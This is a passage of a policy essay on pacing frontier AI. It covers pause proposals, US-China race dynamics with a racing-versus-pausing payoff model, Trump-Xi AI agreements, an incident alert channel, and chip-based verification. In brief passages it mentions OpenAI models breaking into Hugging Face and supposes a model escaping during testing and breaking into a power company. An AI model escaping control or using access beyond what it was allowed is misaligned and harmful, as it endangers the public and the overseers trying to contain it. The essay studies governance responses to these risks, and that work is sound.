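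Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although the rise could have had other causes. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This is the information problem in the assurance game, which neither company's pause solved.

### Too much, too little, and who decides

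President Trump, who sees AI as a race to be won, dismissed the calls for a slowdown. If the main danger is a rival country getting ahead, even a well-designed limit could be a mistake. But this argument is much stronger against a long halt in the United States alone than against embedded evaluators, who need not slow developers down much.

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic has offered to slow to about 85 km/h but needs to stop. Waits of 14 days would total only 84 days over six generations of models. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement, because he believes making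 superintelligence safe will take many years.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Ro Khanna believe that only a ban on superintelligence will be enough, and Sanders and Casar have announced a bill to impose one. Under a ban, companies could not keep raising the limit as they became more confident in their own safeguards. A ban makes most sense if nobody can tell in advance which capability will be fatal. The loss would be large if AI can be built safely, since people would give up whatever medical and scientific progress it would have brought. A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone finished building it, and Kaplan's figures show how badly a single measure can rank even existing models.

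Dave Karpf's essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* notes that Anthropic was winning when it proposed a slowdown. None of the technical devices can answer the question in the essay's title. OpenAI says that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", but its plan lets developers set the limits and gives governments no specific role. Amodei's plan answers Karpf's question better because it would give an agency the power to overrule developers, including Anthropic, provided the agency can hire enough experts who do not depend on the companies. Congress would first have to pass a law granting that power, either over the president's opposition or after changing his mind.

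## The United States and China

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown mainly because of China. American laws and pledges do little to constrain Chinese developers. Amodei left coordination with authoritarian governments to the third step of his plan.

### The argument for staying ahead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, manages relations with China on AI. He said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter", and even America's large defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He has also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

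Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, argues that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, while being first would help the country deal with them (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026). He opposes a pause because other countries would keep developing AI.

These remarks make a serious case for keeping the American lead. Washington can stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so an American pause might only change who builds dangerous AI first. The leading country meets new dangers early and can prepare defences before a rival has the same weapons. It also negotiates from a stronger position. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold useful talks with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

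The case against a short delay is weaker. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump estimates the American lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A country 12 months ahead could spend three months on safety and still be nine months ahead.

The American lead may be smaller than Trump thinks, since some Chinese models that anyone can download are nearly as powerful as American ones. In September, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, American companies will struggle to keep a lead, but an American delay would also slow China somewhat.

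### Why racing might be self-defeating

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Katzke and Futerman (2025) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to develop AGI are also reasons not to.

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But they argue that a state that saw its rival about to succeed might attack first because it feared that advantage. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. Even if the United States won, a few people could end up with enough power to endanger its democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

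Rendall and colleagues describe how a war could start even if neither side planned one. Unlike missiles, AI is hard to count, and its abilities are hard to measure, so both sides might expect to win. A state might also fire sooner in a crisis if it feared that its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers.

Some analysts doubt that AI would let one country dominate its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal the technology behind any advantage. If they are right, countries have less reason to race, and a rival has less reason to start a war.

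### When two states would both pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In the model, two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, so its safety level s is 0.85. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk.

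The leader's advantage in capability is Δ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. A high σ makes the result depend less on who is ahead. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of capability.

The leader does better by pausing if the follower pauses too and

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

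where B is (1 − s)/σ. If the follower races, the leader does better by pausing only when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For the follower, P replaces 1 − P in both formulas. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, they give these ranges of C:

| Lead Δ | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | Never | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
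| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | Never | 2.79 to 4.31 | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | Never | Above 3.56 |

If losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good (C = 2), two equally matched states could settle on either racing or pausing, depending on whether they trust each other. If one state leads by 0.1, both race, because the follower can overtake a leader that pauses. If the lead is 0.2, it is secure enough for the leader to pause alone, but the follower still races in the hope of overtaking.

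Roussel and colleagues write that racing is most likely when the states are nearly level. But by their formulas, the range in which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when one state has a small lead.

The model leaves out much that matters to Bessent and Clayton. In the model, a pause removes all risk of losing control, and one of the states still builds superintelligence afterwards, which makes pausing look better than it would be if researchers used the time badly. The states also choose only once, so neither can discover cheating and respond.

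In practice, each government's choices depend on how bad it believes a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but their evidence is mostly Western polls, open letters and government actions, including an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. This evidence shows little about what leaders in Beijing believe.

### What the two sides disagree about

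Much of the dispute is about the numbers that go into this model. If losing were less disastrous, with W at 0.7 instead of 1, two equally matched states could settle on a pause once C passed 0.81 rather than 1.59. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, C would have to pass 3.76, even though the model also reduces the speed gained by racing. Someone who thinks control is likely and defeat permanent will therefore want to race, someone who thinks the reverse will want to pause, and both can be rational.

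Clayton's argument depends on America being able to control the superintelligence it builds, because being first is no protection if the system escapes its maker. Bessent's argument depends on a loss in the race being permanent, but that prospect also makes a rival most afraid of an American victory. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark is the reaction that *The Manhattan Trap* would predict.

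They also disagree about whether China would hold back if America did. If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, Bessent's "China won't pause" may be true of AI in general but less so of the most dangerous systems. China would then give up less under an agreement to limit only those systems than under a general pause.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

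Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. Before the first meeting ended, Bessent announced a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. But nobody signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system in Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, the countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). China's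 government also announced the channel.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he described a further agreement, on military AI, which does not appear in the Chinese account.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still unclear |
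|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a session by November | A session on AI in November | Results |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Who runs it, what counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
| Human control | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control | Definitions and monitoring |

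Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the phrase about human control to Xi and does not present it as a joint commitment. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

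Bessent's own wording varied within one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under the second version, a person could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target.

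The incident channel is more promising because both governments have announced it and both would benefit. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A message explaining what had happened and how to stop the model could prevent a crisis. But by November 17, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

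A fast line to the Chinese government will also be of little use if a warning takes a week to reach the US government. OpenAI did not find out about its models' break-in at Hugging Face until days after it began, and no federal law requires a developer to report such an event.

None of this slows the race, and Trump does not want it to. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival.

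### Rules and pledges inside China

China's rules are stricter than America's in some respects. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But many of the duties concern content, which must uphold "core socialist values", and the measures exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little about risky training or internal use.

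In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their systems. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had signed the Seoul commitments earlier that year.

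The promises resemble those that American companies made to the White House in 2023 and have the same weakness, which is that outsiders cannot easily check them. Chinese companies do face a regulator that can take their products off the market, but a foreign government has no way of knowing whether that regulator would act against a company that was helping China catch up.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

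On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it and Britain is less of a rival to either. Xi, Bessent and Burnham all say that humans should stay in control, so a statement of that principle may be easy to sign. Binding rules would be much harder. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Incident disclosure may be the best place to start, since the United States and China have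 already agreed to some of it.

### How one state could check another

An agreement to limit training would need a way for each state to verify that the other was complying. Frontier training uses large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The same run would take almost eight years on 1,000 hidden chips. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still make large-scale cheating difficult.

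Inspectors could begin by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the number of chips in declared data centres. Satellite images and electricity use could help them find undeclared data centres. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the 32,000 chips would need about 45 megawatts. That much electricity use is hard to hide, but an ordinary data centre could use the same amount, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

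Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check whether the record matched the saved weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks, so cheating that evaded one might still be caught by another. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

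States could start declaring their data centres, admitting inspectors and protecting whistleblowers now. But Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical monitoring tools. Each state would also have to be sure that the other's monitoring devices were not being used to steal its models.

Counting chips has limits even when it works. As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer chips to train a dangerous model, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. Counting chips also wouldn't help much with the military agreement, because an army could remove the human from a decision by changing its software.

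### Export controls as help and hindrance

The United States limits which chips its companies may sell to China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips.

US export controls on chips can support cooperation with China. They protect the American lead, which gives the United States some time to work on safety, and it could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese limits on training. Licensing also creates records of where chips go, which inspectors would need.

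The same controls give China reasons to distrust American offers. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese government could see a proposal to freeze AI development as a way to make that advantage permanent.

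Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to supply them. That would make verification harder, because inspectors could no longer rely on American sales records.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bigger lead can make a mutual pause either certain or impossible, depending on C. Suppose export controls raise the American lead from 0 to 0.2. If C is 5, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome, where previously both states might have raced. If C is 2, a mutual pause is no longer possible, and the follower races while the leader pauses. Export controls are therefore more likely to lead to restraint if both governments already fear losing control of AI.

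### How the rivalry limits domestic rules

Without an agreement with China, the United States can slow its developers only as far as its lead allows. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposed could delay American AI by up to about five months. If China does not slow down, the United States would keep at least seven months of a one-year lead, but with a four-month lead it could fall behind.

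Many domestic measures, such as incident reports and embedded evaluators, reduce the American lead over China only slightly, so concern about China does little to justify rejecting them. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, so concern about China is a good reason to adopt security measures.

Domestic law also affects what a government can promise other countries. If Trump and Xi agreed to limit training, Trump would have no law designed to make American companies comply. He could improvise, as his administration did when it used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, but a court or a later president might undo such an order. China would have more reason to trust an American promise if Congress had already given an agency the power to stop a training run.
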